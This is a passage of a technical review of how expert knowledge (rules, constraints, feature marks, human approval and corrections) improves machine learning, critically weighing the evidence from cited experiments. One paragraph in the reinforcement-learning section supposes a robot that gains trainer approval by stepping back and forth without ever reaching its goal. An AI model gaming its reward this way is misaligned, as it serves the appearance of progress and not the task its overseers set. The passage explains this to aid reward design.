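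On the same 106 DNA sequences that Towell and Shavlik used, the classifier made five errors with the biologists' rules and nine without them. Even if the rules corrected four errors and introduced none, a difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in eight.

For breast cancer, the two rules covered only 32 of 110 patients and were right about 22 of them. A classifier trained on the rules alone extended them to all the patients and was 66.4% accurate. A standard support vector machine trained on patient data reached 66.2%, and combining the rules with the data didn't noticeably improve accuracy. The rules seem to have worked as well as the labels, but Fung and colleagues don't report how often the more common outcome occurred, so both classifiers may have learned little.

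### Constraints on combinations of outputs

Some constraints concern several outputs of a network at once. An image of a handwritten digit shows exactly one digit, and the roads in a route must join up. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turn such a statement into a penalty:

semantic loss = −log(probability that the outputs satisfy the constraint)

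The calculation treats each output as the probability of an independent yes-or-no event. If a network gives three classes 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the probability that exactly one is true is 0.68 and the loss is 0.38. For outputs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the probability is 0.45 and the loss is 0.80. The loss therefore pushes the network towards a high output for one class and low outputs for the rest, without specifying which class. It needs no label, so the network can also learn from unlabelled images.

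| Images | Labels | Accuracy without the constraint | Accuracy with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| | 1,000 | 94.3% | 98.8% |
| | All | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Clothing | 100 | 69.5% | 86.7% |
| | 1,000 | 80.9% | 89.7% |
| | All | 89.9% | 89.8% |
| Ten kinds of object | 4,000 | 77.1% | 81.8% |
| | All | 91.0% | 90.9% |

The curves meet once all the images have labels, because a network that fits its labels already satisfies the constraint. But the constraint accounts for little of the gains with 100 labels. Xu and colleagues also trained the digit network with a standard penalty on unconfident predictions, which doesn't use the constraint. With 100 labels, it reached 96.3% and achieved about nine tenths of the improvement. The 100 labels don't include the 10,000 images they set aside for validation.

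More complicated constraints can help even when every example has a label. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path across a small grid, using 960 labelled grids. Adding the penalty raised the share of its answers that were valid paths from 7% to 70% and the share that were completely correct from 6% to 29%, although its accuracy on individual steps fell from 86% to 83%.

### Several kinds of constraint at once

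Karanam, Mathur and colleagues (2024) combined several kinds of expert knowledge in one model in *A Unified Framework for Human-Allied Learning of Probabilistic Circuits*. A probabilistic circuit is a network of sums and products that can calculate the probability of any combination of variables exactly, so a program can measure how far the circuit violates a statement about probabilities. For diabetes in pregnancy, an expert might say that the risk rises with age, that age and body mass index (BMI) together raise it more than either does alone, or that BMI doesn't depend on age among women who have the condition.

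Training starts with the circuit that best fits the data. The program then maximises

log-likelihood of the data − λ × total violation

In most of the experiments, it multiplied λ by ten after each round and stopped when no violation remained or after ten rounds. The results below are for 100 training cases and 100 test cases from networks with known probabilities. Scores closer to zero are better.

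| Data | No constraints | One independence statement | Plus one monotonicity statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar alarm and earthquake | −272 | −138 | −106 |
| Lung disease | −483 | −321 | −285 |
| Travel survey | −612 | −524 | −471 |

On medical data from 3,657 pregnancies, half of them used for training, six monotonicity statements improved the score from −14,574 to −7,288.

Much of these gains may come from extra training. For the data sets in the table, the settings that Karanam and colleagues report give the unconstrained circuit only 100 weight updates. The constrained circuit started from that trained circuit and continued for further rounds. The alarm data has five yes-or-no variables, and treating all 32 combinations as equally likely would score −347. The unconstrained circuit's score of −272 is not much better, even though burglaries and earthquakes are rare and easy to predict,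 which suggests that it had barely begun to learn.

An experiment with images gives stronger evidence because the unconstrained circuits clearly overfitted. Karanam and colleagues represented each handwritten digit as a list of 100 pixel positions and required the circuit to give the list the same probability regardless of its order. For one type of circuit, the constraint improved the average score by 129 points on about 14,500 images of odd digits and by 104 points on about 11,400 images of even digits. With all 31,000 images, the improvement was only 34 points.

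Another experiment tested the same information as data and as a constraint. The training data covered one turn of a spiral and the test data covered two. The advice was a hundred pairs of points showing that the second turn repeats the first. Adding these points to the training data gave a score of −5.1, while requiring the two points in each pair to have equal probability gave −2.7. The form of the advice clearly mattered, but its weight may have mattered too, since a few hundred points among 10,000 examples have little influence.

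In a test of noisy advice, replacing up to 40% of the matched pairs of digit lists with random ones hardly changed performance. The errors were random, so the test doesn't cover an expert who is consistently wrong about one kind of case.

### Hard and soft constraints

Most of the methods so far use soft constraints, which penalise violations but allow them. A hard constraint makes violations impossible. For monotonicity, the usual approach, according to *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025), is to design the network so that it can't represent a decreasing function. In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the network's output step by step until it meets the constraints to within a chosen tolerance, because a penalty during training gives no guarantee about new cases, as the 30% of invalid paths in Xu and colleagues' experiment show. According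 to *ENFORCE* (2025), penalties can also make training harder when the terms in the objective differ in scale.

A soft constraint does not guarantee that the model will follow an expert's generalisation, which can be an advantage when the generalisation has exceptions. Shipping usually costs more over longer distances, but Kokel and colleagues point out that a driver returning home may charge less for a long trip. They compared their soft method with the hard monotonicity constraints in LightGBM, a popular boosting program, and the soft method did better on all 15 standard data sets. Most differences were small, and the soft method had two additional settings to tune.

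There is less reason to let data override a constraint that is certainly true. Many statistical methods apply monotonicity only after training, as *Compensating data shortages in manufacturing with monotonicity knowledge* (2020) notes. *Pinet* (2025) tested the effect of this timing on a set of optimisation problems, using a final layer that moves each answer to a nearby one that satisfies the constraints. One network had this layer throughout training, so it could learn to allow for the correction. Another trained with penalties and received the layer afterwards. The first did about ten times better on the paper's measure of solution quality.

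Hard constraints can also require a larger model. In most tests in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), a monotonic network needed up to twice as many internal features to match an unconstrained one.

A soft penalty may also fail to express what the expert said. Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, report that a monotonicity penalty consistently improved neural networks on 5,000 synthetic examples and 67,498 records of taxi-like rides in Chicago. Their program fits a straight line to the network's predictions for each constrained input. It sorts the cases by prediction and penalises each step by the square of

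max(0, slope of the line × change in the input − change in the prediction)

Changing the sign of the input also changes the sign of the slope, so their product stays the same. The penalty is the same whether the expert says the output rises or falls with the input, so the improvement can't come from the direction the expert gave. It may come from the penalty pushing the model towards a straight line.

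### Whether constraints help most with little data

The image experiments fit the common claim that constraints help most when data is scarce, but a recent test on credit data does not. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) ran three boosting programs on each of five data sets, with and without hard monotonicity constraints, and compared their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random borrower who defaults as riskier than a random borrower who does not.

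| Data | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Average loss of AUC from the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Financial distress | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| Loans between individuals | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |

With 100,000 or more cases, the curves had nearly met. The constraints did not clearly raise AUC on any data set. On the German loans, the difference could have been due to chance, and with only 300 test cases, a small gain or loss could have gone unnoticed. On the Polish companies, the constraints increased the squared error of the predicted probabilities by 13%. Koklev suggests that some of the assumed relationships may not have held.

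Koklev's results may differ from those of Kokel and colleagues partly because of the baseline. Koklev tried hundreds of settings for every model, including settings that limit overfitting, so the unconstrained models already had protection against noise, as with shrinkage in the doctor example.

In *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, first presented in 2005, Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012) used far smaller samples, from one to 50 examples. For each of five data sets, they drew a diagram of which variables influence which, then trained a probability model based on it with and without monotonicity constraints. Both versions generally beat naive Bayes, a standard classifier without such a diagram. But the two versions often tied when examples were fewest, so much of their advantage over naive Bayes at that point came from the diagram rather than the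 constraints.

On fuel economy data, the constraints helped more as the number of examples grew, if the inputs had at least three levels. A constraint on the order of the rates has little effect until there are some rates to order. On breast cancer biopsy data, all the methods performed about equally well with the largest samples.

The constraints were false for a data set on survival after breast cancer surgery. Altendorf and colleagues assumed that survival falls with age and with the number of affected lymph nodes, and has improved over the years. When they divided each input into two levels, the data showed none of these trends. With up to 50 examples, naive Bayes and always predicting the more common outcome both did better than the constrained model. The diagram was also wrong, so the result doesn't show how much the false constraints alone hurt performance. In another test, Altendorf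 and colleagues required each input to have at least a minimum effect, and the models then improved more slowly as the number of examples grew.

### Where the constraints came from

Few of these experiments used an expert's own judgement. The constraints on digits, paths and pixel lists follow from the definition of the task, so they can't be wrong and any programmer could write them. The regions for breast cancer came from doctors' rules, and the credit-scoring company FICO published the expected directions for the home loans. For the shipping prices, Kokel and colleagues consulted logistics experts about 859 shipments, and the advice cut the error by only 2.5%.

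Other constraints contain information that an expert wouldn't have. To simulate perfect knowledge in their small tests, Karanam and colleagues took the independence statements from the networks that had generated the data. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Explainable Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) describes a program that extracts monotonicity statements from the patient data. Such statements may make a model easier to explain, but they add no information beyond the data. If the extraction includes the test cases, the constraints also leak some of the answers.

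Constraints taken from published work can indirectly leak test answers. Kokel and colleagues took many of their statements from earlier work on the same data sets, and the researchers who did that work may have seen which trends hold in the full data. Koklev checked the directions against the training cases only. Altendorf and colleagues did not look at the data at all, though they did read earlier publications about it. This precaution mattered on the surgery data, where their constraints failed. Anyone who had checked those constraints against the full data set would probably have dropped them, making the average benefit look larger than an expert could achieve without seeing the data.

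## Telling the model which features or regions matter

An expert who can't state a rule or a constraint may still be able to point out which inputs matter. A doctor can circle the lungs on an X-ray, and a reader can underline the words that make a film review negative. This advice is called feature feedback, and it leaves the model to learn how those inputs matter. There are two main ways to use it. In a model with one coefficient per input, the marks can change the prior on the coefficients. In a neural network, the training objective usually includes a penalty for relying on anything outside the marked region.

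### Changing the prior on marked variables

Micallef, Sundin and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Elicitation of Knowledge on Feature Relevance Improves Predictions*, tried the first approach with real advisers, which few studies of advice do. Their program had to predict how heavily research in artificial intelligence would cite a document, given the document's keywords. They had 162 documents and 457 keywords, and trained a linear regression on half of the documents. With far more coefficients than documents, many sets of coefficients fit the training data equally well, so the result depends heavily on the prior:

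coefficient ~ N(0, σ₀²) for an unmarked keyword

coefficient ~ half-N(0, aσ₀²) for a keyword marked as relevant

The first prior is a bell curve around zero, which is ordinary shrinkage. The second is the positive half of a wider bell curve, because "relevant" here means that the keyword goes with more citations. Marking a keyword as relevant therefore indicates both that it matters and that its effect is positive. The program estimates the multiplier a, with a prior expectation of about 6.

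The model also assumes that the keywords together explain about 10% of the variation in citations, and the marks change how much of this each keyword is expected to explain. Without marks, σ₀² is 0.1/457, and a typical coefficient is about 0.015 in size. If an adviser marks 100 keywords and a is 6, σ₀² falls to 0.1/(357 + 600). The expected coefficient of a marked keyword is then 0.02, and the typical size of an unmarked keyword's coefficient falls to about 0.010. A keyword the adviser rejects has the same prior as one the adviser never saw, so only the answer "relevant" changes the predictions.

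The advisers were 23 doctoral students and postdocs with at least two years of research experience in machine learning. Each judged 200 keywords, ten at a time, in about half an hour. Their advice reduced the average squared error on the other 81 documents from 0.93 to 0.84 times the variance of the citation counts. The error fell for all 23 advisers.

For 12 of them, the program asked about keywords chosen at random. For the other 11, it scored each keyword by how likely the adviser was to call it relevant, added a bonus if it was unsure, and asked about the highest-scoring ones. It based its predictions on how keywords cluster in about 8,500 other documents. The error fell roughly in proportion to the number of answers when the keywords were random, and faster at the start when the program chose them by score (p = 0.026).

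Advice helped in this study even though the baseline already had shrinkage, a comparison that many other studies leave out. But the advice from all 23 advisers was tested on the same 81 documents. Their agreement suggests that a 24th adviser would help on those documents, but it is much weaker evidence that advice would help on others. The advisers also saw a summary of the training data beside the keywords and were told to use it, so some of their answers may have repeated information the regression already had.

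Sundin, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation*, applied a similar idea to a harder problem. They predicted how blood cancer cells from 51 patients would respond to 12 drugs, using 3,032 genetic features. Their prior sets each coefficient to exactly zero unless the feature is relevant:

coefficient = 0 with probability 1 − ρ, or a draw from N(0, τ²) with probability ρ

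The program treats an expert's answer as evidence about relevance, and initially assumes that experts are right nine times out of ten. If ρ is 1/3, the odds that a feature is relevant start at 1 to 2. The answer "relevant" multiplies those odds by nine, which raises the probability to 82%, while "not relevant" divides them by nine, which lowers it to 5%. An expert can also say whether the feature makes the cells more or less sensitive to the drug.

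Only two experts took part. They filled in a form covering 2,016 pairs of a drug and a feature.

| | Doctoral candidate | Senior researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, direction known | 81 | 206 |
| Relevant, direction unknown | 372 | 26 |
| Not relevant | 0 | 13 |
| Don't know | 1,563 | 1,771 |
| Squared error (0.93 without advice) | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Always predicting the average response gave an error of 1.06. Using the data from 51 patients lowered this by 0.13, and adding the senior researcher's advice lowered it by another 0.07. The senior researcher called fewer pairs relevant than the doctoral candidate did, but gave a direction far more often. Sundin and colleagues found that directions helped more than relevance alone. With only two people, we can't separate the effect of seniority from the effect of the kind of answer.

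Both experts had seen the patient data before. They were told to answer from general knowledge, but may have remembered some of the results. The researchers planned to recruit people new to the data for later work.

In a replay of the two experts' answers, a program that asked first about the pairs most likely to change its predictions reached half of the final improvement with 23% as many questions as it needed in random order. Asking fewer questions matters because both experts answered "don't know" for more than three quarters of the pairs.

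### Penalising reliance on the wrong inputs

A neural network has no single coefficient for a pixel, but it does have input gradients, the measures of sensitivity that Pukdee and colleagues used to rule out models. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead added them to the training objective:

loss = error on the labels + λ₁ × sum over irrelevant inputs of (gradient of the summed log probabilities)² + λ₂ × sum of squared weights

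A person marks the irrelevant inputs, and a penalty pushes the gradients at those inputs towards zero. These are gradients of the sum of the log probabilities the network gives to all the classes. Ross and colleagues chose not to require large gradients at relevant inputs, because a confident model can legitimately have small gradients everywhere.

In the simplest case, a two-class model gives a marked input the weight w and the first class the probability p. The penalty for that input is then

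λ₁ × w²(1 − 2p)²

With w = 2 and p = 0.9, the squared part is 2.56. Halving w while p stays the same cuts it to 0.64, as the person intended. But lowering p to 0.7 while w stays at 2 has the same effect, so the model can reduce the penalty by becoming less confident, whether or not the person marked the right inputs.

One experiment closely resembles the choice between links and money in the mail filter. The images were five pixels by five, and either of two rules separated the classes perfectly: whether the four corners had the same colour, or whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. The network learned the corner rule every time. When Ross and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the other rule.

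Marks could also greatly reduce the number of labels needed. When the researchers marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. When they marked only the corners as irrelevant, the network did worse than without marks until it had enough examples, probably because the remaining rule, though valid, was harder to learn.

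Another test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images the shade was random. The network's accuracy was 55% without marks. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised it to 96%, matching a network trained on ordinary digits. In both tests the researchers had added the pattern themselves, so the marks were perfectly accurate.

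Later methods penalise other signs of which inputs a network uses. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes a version for text that adjusts a language model's attention weights, which set how strongly it draws on each word, to match a person's marks. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) penalises a robot controller's internal activations outside a marked region, though a vision-language model marks the region instead of a person.

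### The same gain from random marks

Researchers then applied such methods to visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about photographs. Models often ignore the photograph and give the usual answer to that type of question. The VQA-CP test reveals this because the common answers in its training data differ from those in its test data. Two methods that trained models to rely on the image regions people considered important raised accuracy on VQA-CP by eight to ten percentage points.

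Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training for two methods, HINT and SCR, with irrelevant or random marks instead of human ones. HINT ranks regions by importance, while SCR divides them into influential and other regions. The irrelevant marks reversed the human scores, so the least important regions became the most important. They generated the random marks either once or again on every pass through the data.

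| Marks | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, new on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The human marks made no detectable difference to accuracy. Models trained with human marks and models trained with worthless marks were right or wrong on the same questions about 90% of the time. The human marks made the models somewhat more likely to rely on the relevant regions, but at least 70% of correct answers still depended most on a region outside the three most relevant ones.

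Shrestha and colleagues argue that the methods worked by making the models fit the training data less closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84% to about 75%. This looser fit made the models rely less on which answers were common in training, which helped on a test where other answers were common. On a data set with the same common answers in training and testing, the methods reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. The researchers then tried a penalty that needs no marks and pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applied to 1% of the training questions, it reached 48.9% accuracy.

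This control matters for every claim about advice, because adding advice changes more than what the learner knows. It can add a penalty, more training steps or another setting to tune. A comparison with an unadvised learner measures all of these together:

gain over no advice = gain over worthless advice + gain of worthless advice over no advice

HINT gained 8.1 points in total, but only 0.1 points came from the content of the human marks. Many experiments with rules and constraints, including those of Das and colleagues, lack a control that isolates the effect of the advice's content, though Sarkar and Paul did test random and shuffled statistics. For language models, a similar control hides the names of the features. Micallef and colleagues and Sundin and colleagues report no such test, although it would have been easy to run, since a program can answer "relevant" at random as often as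 a person does.

### Replies to the random-mark result

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, set out to find a method that would pass the test. Theirs combines four demands on the model:

- It should answer correctly from the marked regions alone.
- It should be unsure when it has only the unmarked regions.
- It should have small gradients on the unmarked regions.
- Its gradients overall should match the marks.

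They compared it with two models trained without marks. One was an ordinary model, and the other also trained on images with random parts hidden. The table gives accuracy on test questions whose mix of answers differs from that of the training questions.

| Data | Source of the marks | Better learner without marks | VisFIS, correct marks | VisFIS, random marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | Program that drew the images | 39.1% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
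| GQA | Program that wrote the questions | 31.8% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| VQA-HAT | People uncovering blurred images | 29.3% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

The content of the marks clearly mattered here. VisFIS also improved accuracy by 0.8 to 3.0 points on questions with the same mix of answers as in training. But most of the earlier methods in the comparison, including HINT and SCR, did no better than learners trained without marks.

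The results also show that comparing correct marks only with random ones can exaggerate the value of advice. On the CLEVR-XAI images, correct marks beat random ones by 10.5 points but beat the better learner without marks by 4.7, because the random marks had hurt performance. To show that it helps, advice therefore has to outperform both worthless advice and a well-regularised learner with no advice.

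The gain was smallest on VQA-HAT, the only data set whose marks came directly from people looking at the images. That data set also had the fewest training questions, so the smaller gain can't be attributed to the quality of the marks alone. The gain was also smaller with LXMERT, a stronger model that had already learned from many images and captions. With it, VisFIS beat the ordinary model by only 1.1 points on the CLEVR-XAI questions.

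*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) offers another reply, arguing that the marks often failed to reach the model intact. These models work from a list of objects that another program has detected, not from raw pixels. In the paper's experiments, the list contained everything relevant for only 30% of the training questions. Matching the marked areas to nearby objects added a second error, because more than half of the objects counted as relevant were not. Many human marks therefore pointed at the wrong objects, which could explain why they did no better than random ones. The earlier claims still don't hold, because the content of the marks did not produce those gains.

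### When the test data differ from the training data

The grey squares and the common answers are shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in training but not elsewhere. Shortcuts can occur even when every label is right, and as with systematic noise, more data from the same source doesn't solve the problem. Marks could help by separating the shortcut from the real evidence.

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this on chest X-rays. In one task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart. The "shifted" training set took 90% of its healthy patients from one source and 90% of its sick patients from another, and the test set reversed this. The marks were just a circle that excluded the edges of the image. In the other task, boxes marked the signs of pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction in which the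 X-rays passed through the body. The table gives the AUC, for which chance is 0.5.

| Use of the marks | Heart, shifted | Heart, not shifted | Pneumonia, shifted | Pneumonia, not shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Scramble the unmarked pixels | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Match internal activity with and without scrambling | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Penalise the gradient of the difference between classes | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
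| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

Most methods helped when there was a shortcut to remove, but otherwise they brought almost no benefit, and some made the model much worse. The penalty that worked well on digits with grey squares failed on real X-rays. The best result on the shifted pneumonia data, 0.68, was below the 0.76 that a network trained without marks reached on balanced data, so a hospital that can collect balanced data may not need the marks.

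These gains are also optimistic estimates, because Viviano and colleagues chose each method's settings using validation images in which the shortcut was already reversed, as it was in the test images. Someone who doesn't know how future patients will differ wouldn't have such images.

For text, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, found a similar pattern. They trained language models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 1,200 reviews in which people had marked the words that supported the label. One method predicted the label and the marks together. Another learned to extract the important words and then classified the review from those words alone. These are the accuracies for a model called ELECTRA:

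| Test data | No marks | Predict label and marks | Extract, then classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews from the same source | 93.2% | 91.8% | 93.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 72.8% | 75.5% | 84.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 79.0% | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| Tweets | 67.5% | 72.5% | 66.7% |

The marks did not help on new film reviews but helped a lot on Amazon and Yelp reviews. With BERT, an older language model, accuracy on film reviews also rose, from 85.9% to about 90%.

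The researchers also trained a simple linear classifier, which shows how the marks compare with extra labels. With 300 marked film reviews, it scored 72.0% on Yelp reviews. Without marks, it scored 60.2% with 300 film reviews and 55.7% with 1,200. More film reviews did nothing to help it on Yelp, so in this range the marks raised the accuracy it could reach instead of merely saving labels. (Marking the words also takes the annotators' time, which a count of labels leaves out.)

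The benefit disappeared in natural language inference, where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Training BERT to predict the marks together with the label made no clear difference. On text from other sources, the same method lowered ELECTRA's score from 86.5 to 81.9, and extracting words first lowered it to 77.1.

Katakkar and colleagues suggest a reason. People marked only 21% of the vocabulary at least once in the film reviews, but 80% in the inference task. A word such as "amazing" usually indicates the same sentiment in any review, whereas a word in the inference task can support either answer, depending on the other sentence, so knowing that it matters gives the model little to generalise from. The marked words also overlapped more between the two sentences when one followed from the other, which could have taught the models a new shortcut.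 The researchers note that another team did improve performance on this task by using marks to guide a model's attention.

Katakkar and colleagues did not try random marks as a control, which matters more because marking a quarter of the film reviews helped about as much as marking all of them. For BERT on tweets, accuracy was 70.6% without marks, 77.8% with a quarter of the reviews marked and 73.2% with all of them marked. A few marks might be enough, but part of the gain might also have come from giving the model a second task, whatever the marks contained. Katakkar and colleagues suspect that changing the share of marks had an effect like tuning a setting.

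### Better explanations without better decisions

Methods that penalise gradients assume that a model's explanation, a map of the inputs with large gradients, shows what the model relies on. If it doesn't, training can improve the map without changing the model's decisions. Viviano and colleagues found little connection between the maps and the decisions in their X-ray tasks. In the shifted pneumonia task, the method with the best AUC produced maps that overlapped less with the doctors' region than did the maps from the network trained without marks. Ying and colleagues found that maps resembling the human marks were associated with correct answers only when the maps were faithful, meaning that hiding the highlighted parts changed the model's answer.

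In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) separated these effects in a controlled test. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in a corner, a type of background paired with each type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. The marks showing the relevant region were exact outlines of the clothing. They then tested each part of VisFIS separately on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the answer.

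The two parts that act on the explanation increased the share of it that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies of the images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and made the network rely more on the clothing itself. None of the methods brought a noteworthy gain when there was no shortcut. The clothing-only copies also helped much less against the tint, because it covered the clothing too and could not be removed by cutting along an outline.

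Even these gains are upper estimates, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's strength by its accuracy on the test images. They did not include random outlines but proposed training on deliberately uninformative marks as future work.

In this comparison, preparing the guidance before training worked better than applying the same marks through a penalty at every step. Someone can cut out the clothing, add the edited copies to the data with the original labels, and then train as usual with no further human input.

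Researchers are still trying to fix the penalties. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla accept that gradient maps are an unreliable signal, and in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) they also train the explanations to be robust. They report 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) used human marks to supervise the difference between a network's maps for two classes. This raised the AUC for detecting synthetic faces from 0.602 to 0.651, but it helped in only one of the generalisation tests and did not improve performance on the baseline task.

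## Human corrections, approval and comparisons in reinforcement learning

Unlike the learners discussed so far, a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting, and it may act for a long time without learning anything. Suppose a robot earns a reward only for finishing a task that takes ten correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time. Random attempts succeed about once in a million, so at ten seconds per attempt the first reward would take about four months. Until then every attempt scores zero, and the robot has no basis for preferring one way of behaving over another. Advice can change which data the agent collects, as well as how it generalises from them.

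### Four places where advice can enter

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Najar and Chetouani distinguish guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones. Either can be used in several parts of the learning process.

| Point of entry | What the advice changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The score for an action | Each "good" adds a point |
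| Policy | The probability of choosing an action | Approval of a left turn makes left turns more likely |
| Exploration | What the agent does now | A person blocks a dangerous move or takes the controls |
| Stored experience | The past steps the agent learns from | Every training batch includes a person's corrections |

Adding approval to the reward is simple but can change the goal. Suppose a robot earns ten points for reaching a door, plus one point whenever its trainer says "good" as it moves closer. It can step back and forth, collecting a point for each step forward, without ever reaching the door. The trainer can prevent this by deducting a point for every step back, but has to do so reliably.

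Some methods, such as TAMER, use a trainer's approval as the only reward. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes how TAMER trains a model to predict the rating (−1, 0 or 1) that the trainer would give an action. The agent then picks the action with the highest predicted rating. In one experiment with a later version, the agent outperformed its trainers, who only had to recognise good play.

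### Counting approvals

In 2013, Griffith and colleagues proposed policy shaping, which uses approval without adding it to the reward. Each "right" or "wrong" from the trainer counts as evidence about whether an action is the best one in that situation. If the trainer's judgements are correct with probability C, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the action by C/(1 − C) for every "right" and divides them by the same amount for every "wrong". Let Δ be the number of "right" judgements minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the odds start out even, the probability that the action is right is

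C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, each approval multiplies the odds by four, so three net approvals give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.98. With C = 0.55, three net approvals give a probability of only 0.65, and reaching 0.98 takes 20. Because the less reliable trainer also calls many right actions wrong, a net total of 20 approvals takes about 200 judgements on average, while the more accurate trainer needs about five judgements to reach a net total of three. These figures are for one action in one situation.

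The agent can combine the approvals with its own experience by multiplying the odds from each. Suppose its rewards so far favour a different action from the approved one by nine to one. After three net approvals from the accurate trainer, the combined odds favour the approved action by about seven to one, whereas after three from the unreliable trainer they still favour the other action by about five to one. Approval is not itself a reward here, so the agent gains nothing by stepping back and forth to collect it.

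The formula needs a value for C, and if the designer assumes 0.8 when the true value is 0.55, the agent will be far too confident. The formula also assumes that the trainer's mistakes are independent. A trainer who misunderstands the task will approve the same wrong action every time, and each approval makes the agent more certain of it. The same problem occurs when labelling functions are based on the same mistaken assumption. According to Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, policy shaping outperformed other methods with simulated advisers, and later work validated it with human trainers.

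A trainer may also praise a clumsy action at first and stop once the agent can do better, but a method that keeps a running count of feedback still treats the early praise as evidence that the action is right. COACH, a method from 2017, instead takes praise to mean that an action is better than what the agent usually does. In its developers' tests with simulated feedback, whether such methods learned at all depended critically on whether the feedback had the meaning that the method assumed.

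### Taking the controls

A person who takes over from the agent supplies a better action and lets the agent experience what follows. HIL-SERL, the system that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) present in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trains physical robot arms in this way, on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer. The robot's only task reward comes when it completes the task. Training has several stages:

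1. A person steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on their images then decides when the robot has earned its reward.
2. The person performs the task 20 to 30 times. These demonstrations go into a store called the demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises, choosing ten actions a second, while the person watches. The person can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse and then hand back control.
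4. The system saves the robot's own steps in a second buffer, and the person's interventions in both buffers.
5. While the robot practises, a training program repeatedly updates the policy, drawing half of each batch from each buffer.

The equal split stops the robot's own attempts from swamping the human data. If the demonstration buffer holds 4,000 steps and the other buffer holds 32,000, the program draws each demonstration-buffer step eight times as often as each step in the other buffer.

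HIL-SERL does not treat the person's actions as correct answers. It learns a value Q for each action in each situation, which estimates the reward still to come, and updates it towards

reward now + γ × Q of the next action

The policy then shifts towards actions with high values. The discount γ is slightly below one, so a reward is worth less the longer it takes to arrive. For the memory card γ was 0.97. The HIL-SERL robot inserted the card in 4.8 seconds on average, which makes the reward worth 0.23 at the start, while a robot trained to imitate human corrections took 8.3 seconds, which makes it worth 0.08. If a person's correction works but is slow, the robot can therefore learn a faster way.

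Luo and colleagues report success in all 100 trials on each of twelve tasks, and in all ten attempts to assemble a complete shelf. A perfect run of 100 is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took 6. The robots trained by imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, with the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of interventions on most tasks.

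For one of the twelve results, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, the researchers considered corrections impractical and used 30 demonstrations instead, so that result is not evidence for live advice. On the other tasks, the person intervened often at first and less as the robot improved, until it needed no help. The researchers found that specific corrections worked best, and that long interventions that completed the task could make the program overestimate the values of actions, especially early in training.

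### Demonstrations beforehand or corrections during training

To test whether the interventions mattered, Luo and colleagues trained robots without them, using 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so. This compares guidance prepared before training with advice given during it.

| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
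| Imitation of 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Trial and error with 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
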